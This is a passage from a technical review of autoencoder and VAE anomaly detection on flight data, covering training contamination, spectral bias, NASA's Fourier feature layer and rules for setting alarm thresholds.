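Deep VAEs need not follow this formula, but they can also miss anomalies. When Yamaç and colleagues trained one on sharp photographs, its squared error on heavily blurred photographs was roughly a ninth of its squared error on sharp ones, because it reproduced fine detail poorly and blurred photographs have little of it.

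### Contaminated data, gaps between groups and spare capacity

Several papers that Bouman and Heskes cite bear out the NASA team's warning that a network may learn to rebuild anomalies in its training data. The linear formula suggests how common an anomaly has to be for this to happen. Suppose a share $p$ of the training flights have the late flaps of the earlier example, always in the same 15 seconds. The deviation is 2 scaled units in each second, so these flights add $60p(1-p)$ to the variance in that direction, on top of the ordinary 0.0225. If the network has a latent variable to spare, and $s^2$ is also 0.0225, it rebuilds this much of the deviation:

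| Training flights with late flaps | Rebuilt at β = 1 | Rebuilt at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 27% |
| 3.2%, as in the DASHlink data | 99% | 76% |

At $\beta = 1$, if one training flight in 1,000 contains the anomaly, the squared error that should expose the next such flight falls by about 93%. Real late flaps vary in timing, which probably makes them harder to learn, but the pattern fits the effect of $\beta$ in NASA's take-off test. Contamination therefore matters most for recurring hazards, the ones an airline would most want to find.

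Even with clean training data, a network can reconstruct a dangerous anomaly well if normal flights fall into separate groups. Suppose a network is trained on approaches to two parallel runways and has one latent variable that represents sideways position. A value halfway between the two groups may decode into a smooth approach to the grass between the runways, and an aircraft that flew there would get a low anomaly score. Bouman and Heskes found similar blends in a network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s. A mixture of the two digits had a reconstruction error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61. Yamaç and colleagues proved that a linear network can't avoid this problem, because if it reconstructs two groups exactly, it also reconstructs every sum of their members. A nonlinear network can reconstruct the groups and reject the mixtures, but ordinary training doesn't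 require it to.

A network with too many latent variables may copy its input. *BoRAD* (2026) calls this the "identity shortcut". In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), increasing the number of latent variables from 4 to 12 lowered a standard autoencoder's training error but generally made it worse at detecting anomalies.

Simple anomalies are also hard to detect, because a network that can rebuild complicated data can often rebuild simpler data. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in particle physics, where an autoencoder can pick out complex sprays of particles among simple ones but not the reverse. A network may likewise rebuild a steady descent into terrain more easily than a normal approach with several changes of speed and flap setting.

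### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to constrain the network more tightly, with fewer latent variables or a higher $\beta$. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain scans in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 50 increased average precision (the precision averaged over different levels of recall) on simulated disease from 48% to 56%, but it also increased the error on healthy scans by about 11%. Choosing the network with the lowest error on healthy scans would therefore have selected the worst detector of simulated disease. But on real Alzheimer's patients, all the networks did about equally well, so the advantage may be specific to the simulation.

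Tighter limits on the latent layer don't always improve detection. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder to detect possible signs of dark matter among particle jets at CERN. It did little better than chance with six latent variables, and no better with two to five. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) enlarged the latent layer and added connections that bypass it. Their networks often detected anomalies better, without learning to copy the input. On sensor data from a hydraulic test rig, these changes raised a VAE's AUC from 0.88 to 0.92. Finding the right size therefore takes labelled anomalies, just as choosing $\beta$ does.

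A memory module stores a set of typical latent patterns and makes the decoder build every reconstruction from them. This limits what the decoder can produce, but Bouman and Heskes report that the module severely reduces reconstruction quality and complicates training. The benefit is also uncertain. In benchmark results that Yamaç and colleagues compiled, a memory autoencoder scored an AUC of 58.5% on a standard set of photographs, and a VAE scored 58.3%. For an airline, a rare but safe procedure with no stored pattern could repeatedly trigger false alarms.

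Another method is to check whether the latent values are unusual. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes how this can catch anomalies that have a low reconstruction error but lie where few normal examples do. This check would catch the 200-knot approach, whose latent value at $\beta = 1$ is about 6, while nearly all normal flights lie between −3 and 3.

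But the encoder discards information, so an anomaly can have the same latent values as a normal flight. The invented crash would probably have latent values close to those of ordinary descents. Improving the reconstruction score may also weaken the latent score. Senellart and colleagues trained the same VAE from 30 random starts, and the networks that best replaced diseased areas with healthy tissue separated healthy and diseased scans least in the latent space.

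Normalized autoencoders address the gap in the training objective directly. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, turned the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z}$$

The constant $T$ sets the scale, and $Z$ makes the total probability equal 1. Because the total is fixed, a low error far from the training data lowers the probability of the training data. Training lowers the error on real recordings. To remove blind spots, it also raises the error on artificial recordings, which a random walk draws from regions where the error is currently low.

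The random walk makes training slow and unstable. In the CMS Collaboration's first attempt, the errors grew without limit. With a modified objective, detection improved but later declined, even though the training error still looked good. The team then trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. This made training stable and detection strong, but training could take up to ten times as long. The trained detector takes no more computation to run than an ordinary autoencoder.

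It is unclear whether this would work for flight data. The CMS network had 8 inputs, while the example flight window has 3,200 numbers, so a random walk would have a far larger space to explore. Das and colleagues also found that the estimates got worse away from the bulk of the data, where anomalies lie. This happened even on two-dimensional data with a known distribution, where the learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979.

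The last remedy is to train with artificial anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues distort normal examples and train the network to produce the clean version, adding a penalty if its output stays too close to the distorted one. Across 16 tests on damaged photographs, this method reached an average AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.50 for a plain autoencoder and 0.45 for a VAE. It also detected rain and underwater distortion, which were not in the training set. On the handwritten digits, however, it raised the AUC only from 0.893 to 0.897, and it needed a second network and further changes to reach 0.929.

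*OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects that artificial anomalies must match real ones, which nobody knows in advance. The photographs show that the match need not be exact, but Yamaç and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the kinds of distortion used in training. An airline could shift flap movements or add speed errors in its recordings, but experts would have to choose those changes, much as they now choose exceedance limits.

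Whichever remedy an airline uses, it can look for remaining blind spots before relying on the network. Bouman and Heskes recommend decoding points from the latent space and searching for implausible recordings with a low error. A grid of points is enough for two latent variables, but with 256, as in NASA's landing network, the search has to follow the gradient of the error from many starting points and could still miss some blind spots.

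## How can spectral bias hide or exaggerate an anomaly?

A monitor can also go wrong by reconstructing normal data poorly. Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns earlier and better than rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. If the reconstruction follows an aircraft's slow descent but not its quick control movements, those movements add to the error on every flight. This added error can hide a brief fault. Rough air causes more quick movements, so it can trigger an alarm on a safe flight. A VAE's training objective has a similar smoothing effect, which longer training doesn't remove.

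### Slow patterns first

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, trained a network to reproduce the function

$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$$

The three waves have the same height but complete one, three and five cycles between −π and π. The network received 201 values of $x$ with the correct value of $f(x)$ for each. During training, the team used a Fourier transform, which expresses a curve as a sum of waves, to compare the network's output with the target at each frequency. The error fell very quickly for $\sin x$, much more slowly for $\sin 3x$, and last for $\sin 5x$. If training stops early, the network therefore produces something close to $\sin x$, without the narrower wiggles.

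In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to fit a sum of ten waves with between 5 and 50 cycles. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Small random changes to a trained network's weights also damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fast variation seems to need weights that are finely tuned to work together.

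The usual explanation of spectral bias uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much changing the weights to alter the output at one input also alters the output at another. The value is usually high for inputs that are close together, so correcting the output at one point also shifts the outputs around it. Neighbouring errors in a slow wave have the same sign, so these corrections reinforce each other, whereas in a fast wave the errors alternate in sign and the corrections largely cancel.

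The kernel's eigenvectors are the patterns of error that shrink without changing shape, and each has an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$ that sets how fast it shrinks. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, give the size of error pattern $i$ after $t$ training steps as

$$e_i(t) \approx e_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$$

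where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training separates in this way, with a different speed for each pattern.

In ordinary networks, the eigenvalues fall quickly as the frequency rises. Suppose they are inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so the eigenvalues for the three sine waves are in the ratio 1 to 1/9 to 1/25. When training has removed 99% of the error in $\sin x$, 60% of the error in $\sin 3x$ and 83% of the error in $\sin 5x$ remain. Removing 99% of the error takes 9 times as long for $\sin 3x$ and 25 times as long for $\sin 5x$ as it does for $\sin x$.

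The formula is an approximation for very wide networks that learn in very small steps. It implies that spectral bias only delays learning, because every error component with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears on the training data. Tancik and colleagues found that in practice the delay can be so long that a standard network effectively never learns the fast components.

### Frequency in the function and frequency over time

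In the sine example, $x$ could stand for time, and the network gives one output for each moment. A flight VAE instead takes in a whole window, and its decoder outputs all 3,200 numbers at once. "Frequency" can then mean how rapidly the flight signal changes from one second to the next, or how rapidly the network's output changes when its input changes. Xu and colleagues state explicitly that their principle concerns the network's response to its input.

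A signal can change quickly over time but smoothly with the network's input, or the reverse. Suppose a latent variable $z$ sets the strength of a vibration, and the decoder outputs $z$, $-z$, $z$, $-z$ in successive seconds. The signal changes as rapidly as once-per-second data allow, yet each output is a straight-line function of $z$, which is about the easiest function to learn. Now suppose the flaps extend whenever airspeed falls below 180 knots. The flap position stays constant for long stretches, but it jumps as a function of airspeed, so the network has to learn a very sharp response.

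The sine experiments alone therefore don't show that a flight VAE will miss fast vibrations. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) reports that researchers have found that networks learn low frequencies before high ones for both kinds of frequency, though the causes may differ.

One cause of spectral bias in time series is that successive readings are usually similar. If two successive readings each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the slow pattern, in which both move together, has a variance of 1.98, and the fast pattern, in which they move apart, has a variance of 0.02. A linear model trained by gradient descent learns the slow pattern 99 times faster because that pattern has 99 times the variance.

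*Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (Zeng, Wang and Wang, 2026) derives an approximate version of this result for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection. Earlier theory, which assumed independent inputs, had suggested that these networks would largely avoid spectral bias. On synthetic series, the bias returned and grew as successive values became more correlated. Applying a cosine transform to the inputs, which makes them less correlated, substantially reduced the bias.

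The network's design matters too. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied a forecasting model that reads a series in patches. The model captured the fast part of a signal poorly with patches of 16 values and better with smaller patches. Pooling steps in a convolutional VAE also shorten the sequence, so they might have a similar effect, but the team studied a different kind of network.

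The most direct evidence about autoencoders comes from Carvajal Reyes and Tobar (2026), in *Time series generation with spectrally aligned latent flow matching*. They found that in electricity and weather data, high frequencies carried little of the signal's energy but accounted for a disproportionate share of the reconstruction error. They attribute the disproportionate error to spectral bias. However, an autoencoder with too few latent variables would lose the low-energy components even if training were perfect, so the result doesn't show whether the cause was slow learning or a lack of capacity.

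### Smoothing that longer training cannot remove

A VAE has another source of smoothing in its KL term. Its effect can be calculated exactly for a linear network and one component of the recording, such as the height of a single wave. Let this component, $x$, have mean 0 and variance $\lambda$ across normal flights. The encoder produces a latent mean $vx$ and a latent variance $\tau^2$, and the decoder multiplies the latent value by $w$. With an assumed decoder variance of $s^2$, the average loss, leaving out a constant, is

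$$\frac{(1-wv)^2\lambda + w^2\tau^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(v^2\lambda + \tau^2 - 1 - \ln\tau^2\right)$$

The first fraction is the squared error, including the error from the random draw, and the rest is the KL term. Setting the derivatives with respect to $v$ and $\tau^2$ to zero gives

$$v = \frac{w}{w^2+\beta s^2}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\beta s^2}{w^2+\beta s^2}$$

*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) contains the same formulas in matrix form. Write $D$ for $w^2 + \beta s^2$. Putting the two formulas back into the loss reduces it, apart from a constant and a factor of $\beta/2$, to $\lambda/D + \ln D$. This is smallest when $D = \lambda$, so the best decoder has $w^2 = \lambda - \beta s^2$, and the reconstruction follows the same formula as in the 200-knot example:

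$$\hat{x} = wvx = \left(1 - \frac{\beta s^2}{\lambda}\right)x$$

If $\lambda$ is less than $\beta s^2$, the formula would make $w^2$ negative, so the best choice is $w = 0$. The decoder then outputs the average whatever the flight did, a failure called posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same condition and adds that learning $s^2$ during training is not guaranteed to prevent collapse.

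Saremi (2020) proved in *Learning and Inference in Imaginary Noise Models* that changing the assumed variance is equivalent to changing $\beta$ in any VAE with a Gaussian decoder, not only a linear one. Lucas and colleagues traced collapse in linear VAEs to the probabilistic model itself, not only to the KL term. At $\beta = 1$, that model treats any component with a variance below $s^2$ as noise.

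The formula smooths flight data, even though it has no frequency term, because slow changes, such as the descent and the loss of airspeed before landing, usually vary more between flights than quick ones do. It would keep a fast vibration whose strength varied greatly between flights and remove a slow drift that varied very little.

Longer training helps with spectral bias but not with collapse. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) found that once $\beta$ passes a threshold, collapse is the only stable end state of training. This suggests a way to diagnose a real network. If its error on fast content keeps falling with more training, slow learning was at least part of the problem. If the error levels off but falls again when engineers retrain the network with a lower $\beta$, the objective was responsible. If neither longer training nor a lower $\beta$ helps, the network may have too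 few latent variables.

### One slow component and eighty fast ones

Suppose $\beta s^2 = 1$, and normal flights vary in one slow component with variance 100 and in 80 independent fast components with variance 0.5 each. The network reconstructs 99% of the slow component and none of the fast ones. The monitor decodes the latent mean and uses the total squared error as the score.

On an ordinary flight, the slow component contributes about 0.01 and the fast ones contribute 80 × 0.5 = 40. If the components are Gaussian, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80 \times 2 \times 0.5^2}$, or 6.3. Take a threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations, which is about 59:

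| Flight | Average score | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 0.4% |
| Slow deviation of 50 | 40.3 | 0.4% |
| Fast fault of size 4 | 56 | 35% |
| Harmless turbulence that doubles the fast variance | 80 | 96% |

The slow deviation is five standard deviations from normal, but the network reconstructs most of it. The remaining error of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the score. The fast fault adds its full squared size, 16, because the network doesn't reconstruct fast content. It still usually goes undetected, because ordinary fast movements have already raised the score to 40 and made it variable. Turbulence gets the highest score, although nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

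The information needed to find both anomalies is still available. The slow deviation has a latent value of about 5, which adds about 12 to the KL term, compared with about 0.5 on an average normal flight. If the fast fault is confined to one component, such as an oscillation at a single frequency, it is 5.7 standard deviations from normal in that component. A monitor that checked each fast component separately, with a limit of five standard deviations, would catch 74% of these faults and flag only 3% of the turbulent flights. But a fault of the same total size spread evenly over all 80 components would shift each by only 0.6 standard deviations, and the total error would detect it better.

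The monitor still usually misses the fast fault when the network is made to rebuild the fast content, because the network learns to rebuild the fault as accurately as it rebuilds normal movements. With $\beta s^2$ lowered to 0.1 and enough latent variables, it rebuilds 80% of each fast component. The errors shrink to a fifth of their former size, and the squared errors to a twenty-fifth. An ordinary flight's score falls from 40 to 1.6, and the threshold falls from 59 to 2.4. The flight with the fast fault scores 2.2, which is below the new threshold.

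The outcome changes if normal fast content follows a few repeated patterns. Suppose five patterns, each with a variance of 8, make up the same total variance of 40. With $\beta s^2$ back at 1, the network rebuilds 87.5% of each pattern. An ordinary flight scores about 0.6, and the threshold is about 1.8. A fault of size 4 that resembles none of the five patterns adds 16 to the score, which puts the flight far above the threshold.

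Learning rapid changes in the signal therefore improves detection when those changes have a structure that the fault lacks. The changes that occur when a crew extends the flaps or lowers the landing gear probably have such a structure because they follow a standard sequence, while those caused by turbulence mostly do not.

### NASA's Fourier layer

The best-known remedy for spectral bias is to give the network sine and cosine waves computed from its inputs. Tancik and colleagues replace an input $v$ with $\cos(2\pi b \cdot v)$ and $\sin(2\pi b \cdot v)$ for many randomly chosen values of $b$. A network that already receives $\sin 5x$ can pass it on instead of constructing it from $x$. These Fourier features raise the kernel's eigenvalues for fast patterns, so the network learns them sooner.

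*On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) shows with a small model that a larger spread of the random values gives higher-frequency patterns and brings their eigenvalues closer together. But too many high frequencies cause overfitting. When Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points from a curve, adding high-frequency content to the features kept reducing the training error, but the error on points between those 32 eventually rose. They designed the method for inputs with few dimensions, such as a position in an image.

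In January 2026, Akbari Asanjan and colleagues published a test of the idea on NASA's landing data. They first repeated the experiment with the three sine waves. A plain network learned the slow waves first, while a network with Fourier features learned slow and fast waves together.

They then built two convolutional networks for the landings, a plain autoencoder (CAE) and a VAE (CVAE). They tested each network alone, with a layer of random Fourier features, and with a trainable version of the layer in which training adjusts the values of $b$. The layer turns the ten channels into 64 features. The networks learned from nominal flights, and the team trained and tested each one ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the F1 score in per cent, with recall in brackets:

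| Network | Late flaps | Path anomaly | Speed anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | 51.8 (53.5) | 16.6 (10.5) | 9.1 (5.0) |
| CAE, random layer | 69.6 (84.9) | 39.9 (30.7) | 13.2 (7.5) |
| CAE, trainable layer | 71.6 (83.8) | 37.8 (28.6) | 14.9 (8.6) |
| CVAE | 60.8 (59.5) | 18.2 (11.7) | 9.2 (5.1) |
| CVAE, random layer | 70.1 (78.4) | 40.5 (30.9) | 12.2 (6.9) |
| CVAE, trainable layer | 66.2 (72.4) | 35.9 (26.5) | 14.5 (8.3) |

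The random layer improved the CVAE's F1 score on all three anomalies. Precision rose as well, from 62% to 63% for flaps, from 41% to 59% for path and from 51% to 53% for speed. A lower threshold alone would normally raise recall and lower precision, so it probably doesn't explain the gains.

With the layer, the plain autoencoder did about as well as the CVAE, so the variational part added little. Training the layer's frequencies had no consistent benefit, since the trained layer did better than the random one on speed anomalies but worse on path anomalies.

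Even the best network still missed more than 91% of the speed anomalies. A steady deviation in speed is a slow change, which a network can rebuild well, as in the example with 80 fast components, but the study doesn't establish that this is why the networks missed these anomalies.

### Did the layer help by capturing fast signals?

The team interprets the results as evidence that Fourier features improve detection by overcoming spectral bias. The gains are large for flaps and path, but this explanation is less certain.

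One problem is that the layer acts on channel values, not on time. At each second, it computes sines and cosines of weighted sums of that second's ten values. It never compares one second with the next. Suppose one feature is $\sin(2\pi a)$, where $a$ is the scaled airspeed and one scaled unit is 10 knots. A change of 2.5 knots can move the feature from 0 to 1. If the airspeed falls smoothly by 30 knots during the window, the feature goes through three complete cycles.

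The layer therefore turns a slow signal into a faster one and makes the network more sensitive to small differences in value. The convolutional filters that follow it have to pick out vibrations and other quick movements in the recording, because the layer doesn't.

The pattern of gains doesn't fit the explanation very well either. A network that handles fast content better might be expected to find more late flaps, which involve an abrupt change. But the layer more than doubled the F1 score for glideslope departures, which usually develop gradually. Quick corrections by the crew might explain part of that gain.

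The speed results are harder to reconcile. In the team's frequency analysis, the plain autoencoder learned the speed data best overall. With the random layer, it learned fast content better but had difficulty with slow content, and the trainable layer did only slightly better than the random one. Yet both versions with a Fourier layer detected more speed anomalies than the plain autoencoder.

The random layer increased the differences between nominal and anomalous flights in the individual channels that the team compared. For late flaps, for example, the plain autoencoder showed only a small difference in airspeed, while the version with the random layer showed clearer differences in airspeed and angle of attack. Better learning of fast changes in the signals could also have made the anomalies easier to reconstruct, but the results suggest that this wasn't the main effect, at least for flaps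 and path.

The team reports averages over ten runs but not how much the runs differed. The CVAE's gain of 22 points on path anomalies is probably too large to be chance variation in training. Smaller gaps, such as the 4 points between the random and trainable layers on flaps, are impossible to judge without knowing how much the runs varied. The team says it kept the number of inputs and parameters equal across the networks, so network size is an unlikely explanation. Comparing this layer with one that acts along the time axis would help show which kind of frequency matters.

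### Methods that use frequency over time

In *Revisiting VAE for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that VAEs monitoring web services left some temporal frequencies out of their reconstructions of normal data, which made the error on normal points too high. Their remedy, the frequency-enhanced conditional VAE (FCVAE), gives both the encoder and the decoder a summary of the frequencies in the window. One part of the summary covers the whole window, and another covers short stretches of it, giving more weight to those that resemble the most recent one.

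FCVAE's F1 scores on four collections of web and benchmark data were 0.86, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.98, while DONUT, an earlier VAE, scored 0.22, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.94. FCVAE beat the best competing method by much less, about 6%, 1%, 14% and 0.3% of that method's score. All of these F1 scores are inflated because the team picked the best threshold using the test labels and counted a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flagged any point in it.

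Some evidence suggests that the frequency summary itself helped, since it worked better than giving the network timestamps or a similar summary of the raw values. In a large cloud system, FCVAE reached an F1 score of 0.73 over a year, compared with 0.66 for the detector already in use.

However, the frequencies were only part of the design. In tests, performance usually fell most when the team removed a modified training objective that leaves anomalous and missing points out of the reconstruction term. On one data set, removing it lowered a stricter F1 score, which gives no credit for late detection, from 0.63 to 0.44.

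Giving the decoder the window's frequencies can also help it rebuild an anomaly. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by hiding the point being tested, which is the last in the window, when they compute the frequencies. On the same data set, removing this step lowered the stricter score from 0.63 to 0.53. The precaution suits a monitor that checks each new reading as it arrives, but it would do little for an approach in which pitch and engine speed swing back and forth throughout the window, because the frequency summary would already contain the unusual frequency. FCVAE also handles one series at a time, so it can't use relationships between flight channels, and many of its data sets have repeating cycles that a single landing lacks.

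In *Decompose to Understand, Fuse to Detect*, Lian, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated the frequencies completely. They converted encrypted network traffic into images to look for malicious activity. Encryption makes data look random, so these images contain about as much fast variation as slow. Their system, FreeUp, splits each image into a slow part and a fast part, trains an autoencoder on each, and combines the results according to how uncertain each reconstruction is.

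FreeUp reached AUCs of 86.7%, 85.4% and 95.5% on three data sets, compared with 82.1%, 81.3% and 92.8% for a version that didn't separate the frequencies. In the full system, the fast branch alone scored only 57.2%, 67.3% and 78.3%, the first not much better than chance. Adding the two branches' scores gave almost the same result as using the slow branch alone. The improvement appeared only when the system weighted the branches by their uncertainty. This fits the example with 80 independent fast components, where content with no pattern to learn gives a weak signal even with its own network.

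Another option is to change the training loss. Carvajal Reyes and Tobar first trained an autoencoder normally, then trained it further with a loss that gives more weight to errors at high frequencies. The extra training made artificial electricity data much harder to tell from real data, but made almost no difference for exchange rates. They did not test anomaly detection.

In the linear VAE, multiplying a component's squared error by 4 has the same effect on that component as dividing $s^2$ by 4. The network then ignores the 80 fast components only if their variance is below 0.25, instead of below 1. Since their variance is 0.5, the network would rebuild half of each one, given enough latent variables. It would also rebuild half of the fast fault, so the fault would be no easier to detect than before.

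## How is the alarm threshold set?

Without labelled anomalies, an airline has to set the alarm threshold from the scores of normal flights. It decides what share of these flights it can accept as false alarms, then estimates the score that only this share would exceed. Most of the usual rules for estimating this threshold give similar results for a share of 1 in 100, but their results can differ widely for 1 in 100,000.

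### The largest error in a fault-free run

The simplest rule takes $n$ normal recordings with scores $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ and sets the threshold at the largest:

$$h = \max(S_1, \ldots, S_n)$$

The alarm threshold can be set at the highest score among $n$ recorded normal flights. *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) used this rule for an autoencoder that monitored a simulated drone, and *RESAM* (2022) applied it to drone flight logs. If the next normal flight takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, each of the $n+1$ flights is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm on that flight is therefore $1/(n+1)$, or about 1% with 100 recorded flights and 0.01% with 10,000.

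The airline can't choose the expected false alarm rate, because it depends only on the number of recordings. The threshold also depends on a single flight, the one with the highest reconstruction error, so one unnoticed anomaly in the recordings can raise it enough to hide similar anomalies later. Even if the recordings contain 10,000 flights and no anomalies, there is a 5% probability that the true false alarm rate is at least three times the expected 1 in 10,000.

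*RESAM* set its threshold at the maximum reconstruction error over the same recordings that trained the network. A network usually reconstructs its training flights better than new ones, so a threshold based on training errors tends to be too low. This problem affects every rule for setting the threshold, and the remedy is to reserve some normal flights for calibration only.

### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

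Another common rule is

$$h = \text{mean}(S) + k \times \text{SD}(S)$$

where SD is the standard deviation and $k$ is often 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of normal flights exceed this threshold. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, made this assumption for drones, citing the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. Their scores were differences between predicted and measured values, such as the roll angle, which can be positive or negative. The roll errors in their example did look roughly normal.

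Squared errors are different because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. The average of the 3,200 squared errors in the example window would still be close to normal if the errors were independent, but errors within a flight rise and fall together. In the earlier example, rough air multiplied the whole score by 1.8. When several such effects multiply one another, the scores tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal.

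Suppose the log scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores themselves then have a mean of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the threshold for $k = 3$ is 8.13. The logarithm of 8.13 is only 2.10, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.10 standard deviations 1.8% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore about 14 times what the airline expected. Raising $k$ doesn't help much:

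| $k$ | Normal scores | Log-normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.58% |

To reach 0.13% with these log-normal scores, $k$ would have to be 8.5.

NASA researchers met this problem with take-off data. In *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model*, Templin and colleagues found that the squared-error scores had a long right tail. They tried square roots, logarithms and reciprocals, and kept the logarithm because it gave the best detection on average. The threshold on the original scale becomes

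$$h = \exp\left[\text{mean}(\ln S) + k \times \text{SD}(\ln S)\right]$$

In the example, this threshold is $e^3$, or 20.1, and the false alarm rate is the intended 0.13%. The transform puts the threshold in a more suitable place, but it doesn't change the ranking of the flights, so it cannot make the network better at separating normal flights from anomalous ones. If the log scores still have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the threshold will again be too low. The binary cross-entropy scores in the team's late-flap study were close enough to a normal distribution without a transform.

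A threshold applies only to the trained network it was calculated for. Templin and colleagues got thresholds of about 5.70 on the log scale from their better training runs, while a poorer run gave about 5.86, which is 17% higher on the original scale. An airline that retrains its network therefore has to recalculate the threshold, even if the data and settings are the same.

Some researchers choose $k$ from experience, without reference to a false alarm rate. *MLE-UVAD* (2026), a detector for unusual events in video, uses a $k$ of 0.5 for every scene. If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag 31% of the frames.

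### Percentiles and fitted curves

A percentile rule needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The airline sets the threshold at the score that a chosen share of flights exceeds. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) set the threshold for NASA's Curiosity rover at the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, and *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), a study of vehicle networks, used the 99th.

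The rule works badly if the recordings contain unlabelled anomalies. If 3% of the flights are anomalous and have the highest scores, a threshold at the 99th percentile catches only a third of them. The threshold is also unreliable when few flights lie above it. With 1,000 flights, the 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores.

A fitted curve uses all the scores. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a gamma distribution to the errors of autoencoders watching a simulated car's camera. They chose it because a sum of squared normal errors with different variances approximately follows this distribution. If $F(h)$ is the fitted share of scores up to $h$, the threshold for a false alarm rate $\alpha$ is

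$$h = F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

A gamma distribution fitted to one set of VAE errors had a mean of 0.038, and the threshold for $\alpha = 1\%$ is 0.065. The mean plus three standard deviations would give a threshold of 0.068. Although the fitted distribution is fairly compact, its skewness puts 0.56% of it above that value, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution.

For one of the driving networks, a target false alarm rate of 5% produced false alarms in 4.2% of normal driving windows under the conditions the VAE was trained on, and a target of 1% produced them in 0.3%. When the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog, the rates rose to 13.4% and 5.8%, counting only windows that did not lead to a crash or to the car leaving the road. The fit also treated the reconstruction errors as independent, although successive camera frames are very similar.

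The gamma distribution won't suit every score. *Anomaly Detection using Deep Reconstruction and Forecasting for Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses different types of distribution for rotation, acceleration and camera errors. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) uses a Burr distribution, which has a heavier tail, for a VAE's errors on simulated driving. According to that fit, 99.5% of normal errors fall below 35.65.

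The choice of curve matters most for very rare false alarms. A normal distribution with the same median as that Burr distribution, 26.1, and the same 99.5% limit would be hard to rule out from a few hundred reconstruction errors. But for a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 41.9 under the normal curve and 51.5 under the Burr curve. If the Burr curve is right, a threshold of 41.9 produces a false alarm about once in 3,000 tests.

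### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory avoids having to model the whole distribution. The peaks-over-threshold method first picks a fairly high score, $u$, such as the 98th percentile. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed $u$. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain, this distribution describes the upper tail of most well-known distributions if $u$ is high enough. The threshold is

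$$h = u + \frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Here $p_u$ is the share of scores above $u$, $\sigma_u$ is the scale of the excesses, and $\xi$ is the shape of the tail, which is heavy if $\xi$ is positive and has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative. At $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $h = u + \sigma_u\ln(p_u/\alpha)$.

Suppose an airline has 10,000 calibration flights, of which 200 exceed $u$, and wants a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Then $p_u/\alpha$ is 2,000. If the airline estimates $\xi$ as 0, it sets the threshold $7.6\sigma_u$ above $u$. But with 200 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.1. If it is, the threshold should be $11.4\sigma_u$ above $u$, and the lower threshold produces about seven times as many false alarms as intended.

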